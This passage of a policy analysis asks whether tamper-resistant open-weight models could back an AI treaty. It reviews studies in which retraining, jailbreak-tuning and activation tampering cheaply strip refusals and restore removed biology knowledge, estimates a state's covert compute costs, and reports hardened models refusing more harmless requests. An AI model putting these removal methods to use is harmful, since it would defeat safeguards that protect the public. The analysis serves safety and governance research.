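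SpecDef selects some of the model's layers and finds the directions in which each one stretches its input most. It multiplies the stretching in those directions by a large factor, then adds a layer that undoes the increase. The model's output stays the same, so people who only run it lose almost nothing. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

A small example shows why this slows training. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef could replace that weight with two weights, 2,000 followed by 0.001, whose product is still 2. With an input of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the curvature for the original weight is 1. For the new weight of 0.001 it is 2,000², or 4 million, because the other weight multiplies any change to it by 2,000. The learning rate then has to fall by a factor of about 4 million. An ordinary weight elsewhere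 in the model uses the same learning rate, so plain gradient descent needs about 4 million times as many steps to move it as far. The best gradient method still needs about 2,000 times as many. At very low learning rates, rounding can also erase the weight updates.

The example also shows the weakness, since an attacker who finds the pair of weights can multiply 2,000 by 0.001 and get the original 2 back. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general result for a broad class of methods that slow training, including their own. An attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by rewriting the model, which increases its size only linearly. If the rewritten model were twice as large, each training step would take roughly twice as much computation, but the attacker would have undone a slowdown of several thousand times. The proof also doesn't cover attackers with the resources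 to distil the model, that is, to train another model on its answers, and a state might well have them.

Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to defeat them. They conclude that stopping a determined attacker will require a different kind of method.

Even a slowdown that nobody could remove would affect lawful users unevenly. Suppose the hospital trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, which takes about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP, and the firm's coding run takes 10²¹ FLOP. Both run sizes are illustrative, and the times use the chip speed in the MIRI draft.

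| Slowdown | Hospital, one H100 | Firm or state, 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes | 18 hours |
| 10 times | 70 minutes | 7 days |
| 1,000 times | 5 days | 2 years |

The hospital could tolerate any of these. A 1,000-fold slowdown would end the firm's project, both because of the wait and because the run would break the treaty by taking 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit on post-training. The state is already breaking the treaty and could use more chips or try to remove the slowdown. A treaty that relied on the protection would presumably forbid lawful users to remove it.

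### What hardened models have already lost

Even protections against specific harms make models less useful before anyone retrains them, as the developers' own tests of TAR and SEAM showed. Kuo and colleagues tested something closer to everyday use by hardening Llama models of several sizes with each method and giving them ordinary instructions, such as requests for explanations or short pieces of writing. The instruction score in the table measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

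| | Unhardened | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, 1 billion parameters (%) | 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless requests refused, 8 billion parameters (%) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Instruction score, 1 billion parameters | 29.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Instruction score, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 31.3 | 28.9 |
| General knowledge, 8 billion parameters (%) | 68.0 | 63.0 | 47.4 |

The larger unhardened model refused one harmless request in a thousand, while the hardened versions refused about one in forty. SEAM hardly changed the instruction score. TAR lowered it at both sizes, and also lowered the larger model's general-knowledge score by more than 20 points, about twice the loss TAR's developers reported for their knowledge models.

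These figures are rough. Kuo and colleagues trained the protections themselves, and their version of TAR simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original work on weapons knowledge. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses evasive answers. Matching the wording of a reference answer is also a crude test of quality, since a good answer can use different words.

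A protection's effect on lawful users can depend on the model's other protections. Kuo and colleagues developed a method that trains a model to keep refusing even after someone removes the direction in its hidden states associated with refusal. On a small Gemma model, the method alone raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%, but adding it to TAR reduced them from 13.5% to 5%. A treaty body therefore could not predict the loss from using two protections together by adding up their published losses.

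The choice of which subject to remove may matter more to the hospital than these averages. One filter in the Wikipedia experiment removed medicine along with biology, and Glarou and Jaggi's method deliberately suppressed medical text. Either approach could leave the hospital with a model that has too little medical knowledge to be worth adapting to the local language.

### The case for open models

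Tse and colleagues begin their framework for managing the risks of open-weight models by listing the models' benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about a model and look for flaws. Researchers can study its weights directly, which some work on AI safety requires. Organisations can run it on their own machines, which keeps data such as patient records on site. They can also adapt it to languages and professions that large companies neglect. Less wealthy researchers can build on work they could not afford to repeat.

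Some of these benefits would remain even if nobody could retrain the model. The hospital could still run it privately, and researchers could still examine it. The restriction would most limit people who want to adapt the model or build on it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that adaptation matters most to countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing performance in large clusters of these chips. Downloading weights that someone else has trained is one of the few ways other countries can get around their lack of chips.

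*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a country with cheap access to a foreign AI service still can't adapt the model to its own language, laws and institutions. On this view, lower prices don't remove that limit, even though the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. The same argument applies to a hardened model that runs well but resists all retraining.

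The paper also warns that restrictions may push users towards informal channels and providers outside any oversight. Part of its evidence comes from chip export controls, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA processors. Weights are far easier to smuggle than chips, which supports the warning. But people would have less reason to evade a condition that still allowed most models to circulate than to evade a ban.

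The economic value of open models is harder to establish. *Beyond the Binary* notes that few studies have measured it and relies on comparisons with open science and open-source software. It also cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. This count suggests wide interest but does not show how many projects retrain a model or what the projects are worth.

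Supporters of a condition on release can reply that it need not cover every model. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier in risky areas, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety, and notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models are about 400 times larger than others. A condition could also exempt models trained with less than 10²² FLOP, which the MIRI draft would let anyone train without approval. Models already public would remain available too. The hospital could probably find a suitable model among these, but it would miss later improvements.

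A condition that was also limited to named harms, such as biological weapons, would preserve most of the remaining benefits. The firm could keep training its coding agent, and the main drawback would be the loss of quality that Kuo and colleagues measured. This reply is convincing for a weapons treaty, but it does not help the MIRI draft, because the state could keep training its coding agent too.

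To restrict general improvement, the condition would have to make the strongest new models hard to retrain for any purpose. The firm would lose the most because, like the state, it wants to start from the best model available. Tse and colleagues suggest that structured access for vetted users can keep many of the benefits of openness. A developer could let the firm retrain the model on the developer's own servers, where inspectors could see the training run. The firm would get its coding agent but would no longer be working with open weights.

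## What it has cost to remove the protections

Lawful users have reason to accept a weaker or less adaptable model only if its protection lasts. Developers who test their own protections also choose the attacks, and an attack may fail only because it was weak. Since late 2024, independent researchers have attacked many of the same hardened models, and most of the protections failed quickly.

### Changing the order of the data

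In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two protections in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*: representation noising on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 hardened against relearning dangerous biology. They used the models, code and attack settings that the developers had released, and at first changed only the order of the training examples. The original code for representation noising kept that order fixed, so an attack gave the same result every time. The researchers shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

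The developers of representation noising had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But when the data was shuffled, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 at two of the three settings tested.

The results for TAR changed in the same way. The researchers repeated three of the developers' own attacks, each 1,000 steps long. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third partly succeeded, with the model answering about 45% of dangerous questions correctly. In the retest, the best of five runs passed 60% for all three attacks, not far below the unhardened model's 70%. The published figures were accurate and fell within the range of the new results, but each was only one result from that wide range.

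An attacker needs very little compute for further runs. If each step again processes 64 texts of 256 tokens, five runs take about 4×10¹⁸ FLOP in total. That is 1/2,500 of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could in principle finish in about four minutes.

Another small change, replacing the developers' training program with a widely used public one, also made the researchers' attacks more reliable. They got past the protections in the first released version of TAR without retraining it. When they changed the format of the questions and read the model's whole answer, its score rose from about 25% to over 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues corrected this in the second version, but that model reacted badly to harmless biology questions as well.

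Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked partly by making the first few steps of retraining unstable. An attack that avoided the instability recovered most of the knowledge every time. If they are right, the knowledge was still in the model, and the failed attacks became unstable before they could recover it. They found more direct evidence of this for representation noising, where training on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on supposedly harmless biology texts also restored its dangerous knowledge, but this is weaker evidence because TAR's developers later found dangerous material in the supposedly harmless data they had used.

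### Restoring knowledge in sixteen steps

Testing a model only with prompts can miss abilities that a different prompt or a little retraining would reveal. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, therefore proposed making tampering a routine part of evaluation. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to remove knowledge of dangerous biology, and saved several versions of each. They then tried eleven attacks on all 65 resulting models, five using only prompts and six altering the model's weights or activations.

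The retraining attacks, which used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, undid every unlearning method that had left the model generally useful. Under the most effective tampering attack, accuracy on the dangerous questions rose from 26% to 66% with circuit breaking and from 29% to 65% with representation noising. A single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Assuming 512 tokens per example, training a model of this size on 128 examples takes about 3×10¹⁵ FLOP, less than a millionth of the reporting threshold.

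TAR was the exception. Only one of nine retraining attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points, and the most effective tampering attack reached 36%. But the hardened model scored 1.2 out of ten for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary model, and often could not write fluently. Che and colleagues therefore call its resistance unremarkable. Their result is compatible with the retest by Qi and colleagues, whose attacks were about 60 times as long. The two studies suggest that removing TAR's biology protection takes more than 16 steps but no more than 1,000, with a few repetitions.

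A treaty would have to use the absolute amount of compute needed to remove the protections, because these figures don't give a ratio to the compute needed with an unprotected model. An ordinary Llama 3 already answers 70% of the dangerous questions, so an attacker who starts from it needs no compute to add that knowledge, and the ratio would require dividing by zero. For most unlearning methods, the known upper bound is about 3×10¹⁵ FLOP. For TAR it is about 4×10¹⁸ FLOP, provided that the retrained model is fluent enough to be useful.

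Retraining attacks were also a good guide to how much knowledge prompts alone could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own attack, which it had kept secret from the researchers who ran the other tests, and retraining did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. All the models derive from one version of Llama 3, so other model families might behave differently.

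### Removing refusals: TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench*, released in February 2026, to compare how well models keep their refusals under the same attacks. Developers had tested their protections with different attacks and measures of harm, so nobody could tell which protection was best.

The main test covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened and published. The benchmark includes nine kinds of tampering:

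- Two retrain the model on harmless data, as an honest user might.
- Three retrain it on harmful data by changing all the weights, by using LoRA, or by training in several languages.
- Three use "jailbreak-tuning", which teaches the model to give in to a particular kind of manipulative prompt.
- One leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal numbers while it runs.

The tests of TAR had shown that an attack's success depends heavily on its settings, so the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with an attack, or about 7,500 attempts in all. They kept the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The benchmark thus reverses the definition of the cost of tampering, since it fixes usefulness and effort and measures the greatest harm.

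The limit on lost usefulness was important because, without it, the most harmful version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complied with the harmful request and how specific and convincing it was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain retraining on harmful data was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains little from knowing the most sophisticated method.

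Only two of the five hardened models showed any improvement. Triplet, which the benchmark lists as CRL, helped against harmless retraining, where its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary Llama. Its worst score under malicious attack was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only 18% on the general test before any attack, while the ordinary model scored about 45%. Part of this gap arose because the TAR model often ignored the required answer format, but it still scored only 24% when a language model graded its answers by content.

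The benchmark limits how much usefulness an attacked model may lose compared with the same model before the attack. A successful attack on TAR therefore had to preserve only nine tenths of a very low score. A state that wanted a capable model would also have to restore the abilities that the hardening had destroyed, and the benchmark does not measure how hard that would be.

Published models might have been poor examples of their methods, so the researchers also applied seven protections themselves to two versions of Llama 3 and one of Qwen3, all with 8 billion parameters. They then repeated the attacks. The table shows average scores across the malicious attacks.

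| Protection | Harmfulness after attack | General ability before attack |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | within 0.04 of the unprotected model on the Llama assistant and Qwen3 | – |
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on the Llama assistant, no effect on the other two | – |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | 0.70 or more on Llama | down from 38–46% to 7–9% on Llama |

None of the seven produced a model that was both strongly resistant to tampering and useful. The data and settings used in training may partly explain CTRL's poor result, because ordinary training on the same mix of data caused similar damage.

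The choice of scorer affects how good TAR looks. In the main results, the scorer was a general-purpose language model following written criteria. When the researchers instead used a smaller model trained specifically for scoring, the published TAR model averaged 0.41 and the ordinary Llama averaged 0.76. On that measure TAR is a substantial protection, although it still damages general ability. The ranking of the hardened models is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

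Larger models did not resist tampering better. In a shorter test of ordinary models with 30 attempts each, retraining on 64 harmful examples brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen to a score of 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama to 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter versions had reached 0.81 and 0.83. Whether a developer had released a base model or a finished assistant made no consistent difference, so a treaty could not gain much by allowing only one of the two. After tampering, Qwen3 assistants were somewhat less harmful than their base models, while Llama 3 assistants were more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers.

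*TamperBench* tested only whether models refuse. It included no models trained on filtered data, and its results do not measure how hard it is to restore missing knowledge or to make a model better at AI research.

### Tampering without retraining

Tests that cover only fine-tuning can also miss cheaper attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examined tampering that involves no training. An attacker who runs a model on private hardware controls all of its input, including text that a company would normally write, and can change its internal activations directly.

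The study applied both kinds of manipulation to three models: a 9-billion-parameter Qwen, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered and safety-focused data, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructing safeguard. Harmful answers increased substantially, even in models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also found that TAR and SEAM fail against tampering that takes fewer resources, and that their own defence makes such attacks only somewhat less successful.

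A state may not need to do even this small amount of work. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of public text models have already had their safeguards disabled by fine-tuning. Once somebody has published a model with its refusals removed, everyone else only needs to download it.

Attacks on refusals only give access to capabilities a model already has, so they matter less to a treaty focused on general improvement than the benchmark scores suggest. But they show that a certificate based on fine-tuning tests would be weak evidence of whether a model's refusals can be removed.

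### What a well-resourced developer could add

Few developers publish tests of what their open-weight models can do after someone removes the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading developers test this rigorously. OpenAI is an exception. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the 120-billion-parameter version to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

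They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not have built such a model from scratch. The million dollars is an assumption about the attacker, not a measured cost. At an assumed $3 an hour, it would pay for about 330,000 hours on an H100. By the speeds in the MIRI draft, that is enough for slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the limit on post-training. The assumed attacker could therefore be much larger than a secret project on 16 chips.

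A further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests easily reduced its refusals to nearly zero, without lowering its score on a test of scientific reasoning. The model had only ordinary safety training, so the result is not evidence about models hardened against tampering. It does show that refusals in a model of this size are no harder to remove than in the small models that academic researchers usually test.

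The retrained model improved on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had learned to search the web better. It usually did better than other open-weight models, though the researchers had not retrained those. In tests by SecureBio, an independent organisation, it scored about the same as o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

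The study also helps explain why filtering seemed ineffective in gpt-oss. OpenAI had removed some harmful text but only halved several biology datasets. The model performed about as well in biology as a similar closed model trained without that reduction. Halving those datasets is much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result is weak evidence against filtering in general.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, the model solved nothing without hints. Other methods, including imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. Most failures had little to do with hacking and occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early.

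Wallace and colleagues attribute this to the extensive reinforcement learning that gpt-oss had received before release. If they are right, a state that starts from such a model may find its general skills hard to improve with a modest training run, which would help the MIRI draft. With a base model, the easy gains from reinforcement learning are still available to whoever trains it next. DeepSeek-R1 gained its reasoning skill through reinforcement learning on a base model. Publishing only base models could therefore leave a cheating state with more to gain from a given amount of post-training.

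The study did not test skill at AI research, because the researchers considered gpt-oss far from a dangerous level in that field and thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. They also did not try further pre-training, which might have added more knowledge than reinforcement learning did. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it used the results in deciding to release the model, but the outside tests in biology supported the same conclusion.

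### The costs compared

The table separates attacks that restored knowledge from attacks that removed refusals. The FLOP figures are estimates based on the assumptions already given, and a dash means there was too little information to make an estimate. Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1.

| Protection | Model size (parameters) | Attack budget | Compute or money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restored knowledge** | | | | |
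| Seven unlearning methods (Che and colleagues) | 8 billion | up to 16 steps, 128 examples | 3×10¹⁵ FLOP | accuracy up from 24–32% to 57–71% |
| TAR (Che and colleagues) | 8 billion | up to 16 steps, 128 examples | 3×10¹⁵ FLOP | accuracy up from 28% to 36% |
| TAR (Qi and colleagues) | 8 billion | five runs of 1,000 steps | 4×10¹⁸ FLOP | accuracy up from about 25% to over 60% |
| **Removed refusals** | | | | |
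| Representation noising (Qi and colleagues) | 7 billion | five runs, up to 10,000 examples | – | almost as harmful as unprotected at some settings |
| TAR (Hossain and colleagues) | 8 billion | 40 attempts per attack | – | harmfulness 0.76, unprotected 0.88 |
| CRL (Hossain and colleagues) | 8 billion | 40 attempts per attack | – | harmfulness 0.87, unprotected 0.88 |
| Ordinary safety training (Hossain and colleagues) | 70 billion | 30 attempts, 64 examples | – | harmfulness 0.93 |
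| Ordinary safety training (Wallace and colleagues) | 120 billion | further reinforcement learning | $1 million or more, assumed | refusals near 0% |

All the FLOP estimates are below a thousandth of the reporting threshold. They exclude the work of finding the attack, which took researchers months in some cases, though a state could now skip that work by reading their papers. None of these studies tried to increase a hardened model's general ability, so the table has no estimate for doing that.

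### Where the protections held

Several attacks on these protections have failed. TAR withstood eight of the nine short retraining attacks by Che and colleagues. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still lacked knowledge of dangerous biology after an attack of 10,000 steps, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. None of the tests above included those models, so this result still comes only from the developers' own work.

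Some protections also did better against weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues repeated part of their test with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and they tuned each protection to resist that attack. With the best settings, Booster lowered post-attack harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3, and a version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama assistant. Against the full attack, every version ended at 0.82 or higher. The weaker attack resembles what happens when an honest user's data contain a few bad examples, or when a customer tries to slip harmful data past a fine-tuning service, but someone who holds the weights has no reason to use so little harmful data.

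*TamperBench* searched for attacks that left a model's general ability nearly intact, and it found one for each of the 21 models. This weakens the related reply that many attacks damage the model, although the most harmful Qwen model was damaged and the developers of SEAM and CTRAP rely on such damage.

Qi and colleagues say that the protections they broke may still raise an attacker's costs in some cases. They want developers to state exactly which attacks a protection is meant to resist, and they compare this to how safes are rated. One common rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. Tamirisa and colleagues see their results as evidence that progress is possible, rather than proof that their models are secure.

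Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can hope only to make removal burdensome. No method has yet made refusals burdensome to remove while keeping the model capable in an independent test. The case for filtering out knowledge is stronger but has had less outside scrutiny. These findings fit the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards are much easier to remove once the weights are open.

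## What the extra cost means for a cheating state

A state might pay to tamper with a model even if a future protection made tampering much more expensive. Researchers usually design protections against attackers with fewer resources. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the computing power used for pre-training, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. According to Scher and Thiergart, most work on protecting open weights assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the original training compute. They argue that an international agreement has to consider states willing to use more than 100%, provided they can do so secretly.

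Scher and Thiergart make this point about a different case, in which countries train their models to refuse to help anyone violate a treaty and a state wants to remove that refusal. The same budgets would apply to a state that tampers with a hardened open model. Spending more than 100% could make sense, because a state without the developer's data and methods might need more compute than the developer did to train an equally good model from scratch.

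### What a state can hide

A state can afford far more chips than it can hide. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart add that 1% may still be the relevant figure, depending on how the treaty's inspections work. The table shows why. It assumes one cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared, running at the speed they assume. The last model in the table, from Meta, is the largest open model by training compute, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

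| Original training run | FLOP | Time to spend 1% of that | Time to spend 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run the draft allows | 10²⁴ | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3×10²⁴ | 22 days | 6 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | 9 months | 76 years |

With a single hidden cluster, a state could spend 1% in days or months, but 100% would take years or decades. A state with several clusters could do more. Its secret budget is roughly

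B = N × T × η × 1.37×10²¹ FLOP,

where N is the number of hidden clusters, T is the number of days they run, and η is the share of their output that remains useful when they train one model together over the internet. The last number is what one cluster delivers in a day.

Rahman simulated such pooling with ordinary 100-megabit connections and a two-year limit. Two clusters of 16 H100s, costing about $1.6 million including servers and networking, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with an η of about 0.8. Seven clusters of a newer NVIDIA chip, costing $6.3 million, could match the training of DeepSeek-V3 with an η of about 0.6. These simulations covered pre-training, and Rahman considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to spread across sites.

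Pooling would break the MIRI draft's limit on linked chips. The seven-cluster version would also exceed the draft's limit on memory. But inspectors would have to find the clusters or the link between them, and Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably fail. The link needs less capacity than an average American household connection, and the operators can disguise its traffic pattern.

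The simulation goes well beyond any published run of this kind. The largest that Rahman cites used 4.8×10²³ FLOP to train a model with 72 billion parameters, which is still almost five times the draft's limit on post-training. The 1% assumption is therefore reasonable if inspectors would miss only one cluster. If they would miss half a dozen, a patient state could use as much compute as the original developer did.

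### A worked example

Many large models use only some of their weights to process any one token. These are the active parameters, and the usual rule for estimating compute becomes

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Suppose a state retrains a model with 49 billion active parameters on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models:

6 × (49×10⁹) × (300×10⁶) ≈ 8.8×10¹⁹ FLOP.

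Sixteen H100s would take about an hour and a half to run this attack, at a cost of about $75 if each chip costs $3 an hour, as assumed earlier. If tamper resistance multiplied the compute needed by about 110, the attack would reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold. It would then take 7.3 days on the same chips and cost about $8,400. If the multiplier were about 1,100, the attack would reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit on post-training, and would take about 73 days and cost about $84,000.

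The result depends heavily on the number of tokens, as the table shows.

| Tokens | FLOP, unhardened | Time on 16 H100s | Multiplier to reach 10²² | Multiplier to reach 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 8.8×10¹⁷ | 1 minute | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 30 million | 8.8×10¹⁸ | 9 minutes | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 300 million | 8.8×10¹⁹ | 1.5 hours | 110 | 1,100 |
| 3 billion | 8.8×10²⁰ | 15 hours | 11 | 110 |
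| 30 billion | 8.8×10²¹ | 6.4 days | 1.1 | 11 |

Attacks that remove a model's refusals belong at the top of the table or above it, since they can succeed with a few dozen examples. They would still cost little even with a very large multiplier. A long training run that adds new abilities belongs near the bottom, where a modest multiplier would be enough. But none of the protections tested so far slows that kind of training without also slowing lawful users.

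The multipliers are hypothetical, and the times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic. The formula covers only training, so it leaves out the compute that a model uses in reinforcement learning to generate the attempts it trains on. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a similar point about protections that researchers rate by the number of training steps they withstand. The paper counts only the steps after the attacker has prepared the model and data, so an estimate of the total compute has to include the compute used for preparation.

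Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, and the largest model that Rahman trains on one such cluster has 91 billion parameters, or about 14 bytes per parameter. Training needs this much because the chips must store the gradients and other running totals as well as the weights. Parameters that are inactive for a given token need memory too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about 1,000 gigabytes. At one or two bytes per parameter, such a model has 500 billion to a trillion parameters, and changing all of them would require the memory of six to eleven clusters.

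A state could avoid most of this by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. A 1,000-gigabyte model would then barely fit, and training would probably run more slowly than the table assumes. A protection that forced attackers to change every weight would make the memory limit much more effective. TAR was weakest against LoRA, which its developers used in their most successful attack.

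### Crossing a threshold in secret

An attack that passes the reporting threshold can still stay hidden unless tampering takes more compute than B. If the state runs one cluster for six months, the attack on 300 million tokens would need a multiplier of about 2,800 to exceed B. The figure rises to about 4,500 with two clusters at Rahman's efficiency and about 12,000 with seven. Finding more chips or reducing the size of cluster that may stay undeclared would lower these figures, and a treaty could provide for either without hardened models.

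A smaller attack would be legal, because Article IV leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP free of oversight. Article VIII restricts research into better training methods and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds, but it doesn't mention removing a model's protections. Article I's ban on advancing towards superintelligence is unlikely to cover an hour of training that removes refusals.

A treaty that relied on hardened models would therefore need to prohibit tampering with them at any scale, and probably also publishing the altered weights. Inspectors would rarely see a violation directly, but an engineer who knew about one could report it as a breach of the treaty, and other states would have grounds to ask for an inspection. The prohibition would need an exception for people who test the protections.

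### Data, staff, failed attempts and delay

Gathering data would probably not expose a programme. Downloading public papers and code leaves little trace, and a government can get the rest from its own laboratories.

The people working on a secret programme are harder to hide. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them. Scher and Thiergart recommend protecting whistleblowers and interviewing AI staff, partly because neither requires new technology. But tampering requires less skill than building a leading model. Once researchers have published an attack, a small team of competent engineers can repeat it, and a team of ten is much less likely to leak than one of a thousand. If developers introduced a new protection, the state would need more specialists until somebody found a way around it. If AI systems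 become able to do such research themselves, even fewer people might know about the programme.

Failed attempts add to the compute. If nine attempts at 10²² FLOP fail before one succeeds, a single cluster is busy for 73 days. The draft's definition of a training run also includes large-scale searches for good training settings, so a systematic search for a working attack might count as one run and pass the reporting threshold even if each attempt stayed far below it. A looser series of separate experiments might not count as one run.

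Delay gives inspectors and informants more time to discover the programme. Rahman expects the risk of discovery to build up over a long operation, which encourages a state to finish quickly, but that takes more sites and more money. Suppose each hidden cluster has an invented 2% chance of discovery in any month. The chance that the programme remains undiscovered after m cluster-months is then 0.98ᵐ. Two clusters for one month carry the same risk as one cluster for two months, so the risk depends mainly on the total compute. The table applies this calculation to the attack on 300 million tokens.

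| Cost multiplier | Cluster-months | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.004% |
| 110 | 0.24 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 12,000 | 25 | 40% |

The calculation leaves out the risks of buying the chips and hiring the staff, which a state would face even for a short run. Those risks may well be larger than the extra risk from a modest multiplier.

Using the model might also expose a state's cheating. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies could detect some economic and military uses of a much more capable system, but that AI development and cyber operations would be harder to spot. The MIRI draft focuses most on secret AI development. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, so a state could start using it without a large data centre.

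### Routes around the condition

So far the cheating state has had no choice but to attack the hardened model. In practice it would take the cheapest route to the ability it wants, so its real cost is

the minimum of {tampering with the hardened model, tampering with an older open model, obtaining the unhardened weights, training from scratch}.

Hardening raises only the first of these.

For a cheating state, the easiest alternative to a tamper-resistant model is an older open model. Many models above the draft's training limit are already public and have only ordinary safety training. Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a model is gone, and almost impossible to reverse the release of a catastrophically dangerous one.

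The unhardened version of a new model may also survive. TAR and SEAM both harden a finished model, so the developer starts with an unhardened checkpoint, or saved copy. The developer can delete it, but other states cannot easily confirm that no copy remains. A government could order a company on its territory to hand over a surviving copy. The United States and China, which would lead the coalition in the MIRI draft, both have leading AI developers. The condition would therefore restrain these two states least, even though they most need assurance about each other.

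The draft could lead to further copies, because it requires a party to hand over checkpoints from any monitored training run if the Coalition Technical Body requests them. A treaty with a hardening condition would need to protect these copies as carefully as the developer's own. Filtering the training data avoids most of this problem, because a developer that filters from the start has no unfiltered version to hand over unless it trains one separately.

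A state with no developer of its own could try to steal the checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart warn that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. The highest level of attack they discuss involves about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few states could attempt this. It also costs far more than the $84,000 of computing in the example, so such a theft would make sense only if tampering were very hard. Stealing from a weakly defended developer could cost much less, and the thousand-gigabyte checkpoint would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

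Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about these routes together. His model compares policies for releasing a powerful AI model, including withholding it. Each actor obtains an adequate substitute after a random time, and each route has its own rate λⱼ, such as the rate for theft or for a foreign release. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait is

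1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … ).

A cheating state needs only one fast route to a substitute model to keep its wait short. In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated adversary denied the original model gets a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and has an 85% chance of getting one within two years. Perfect hardening would affect such an adversary much as withholding the weights would, so on these numbers it would delay the adversary by about a year. The rates behind these numbers are illustrative, not measured. The real delay could be much longer for a poor state with few contacts, and close to zero for a state that can order its own developer to cooperate.

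### A treaty that freezes progress and one that licenses it

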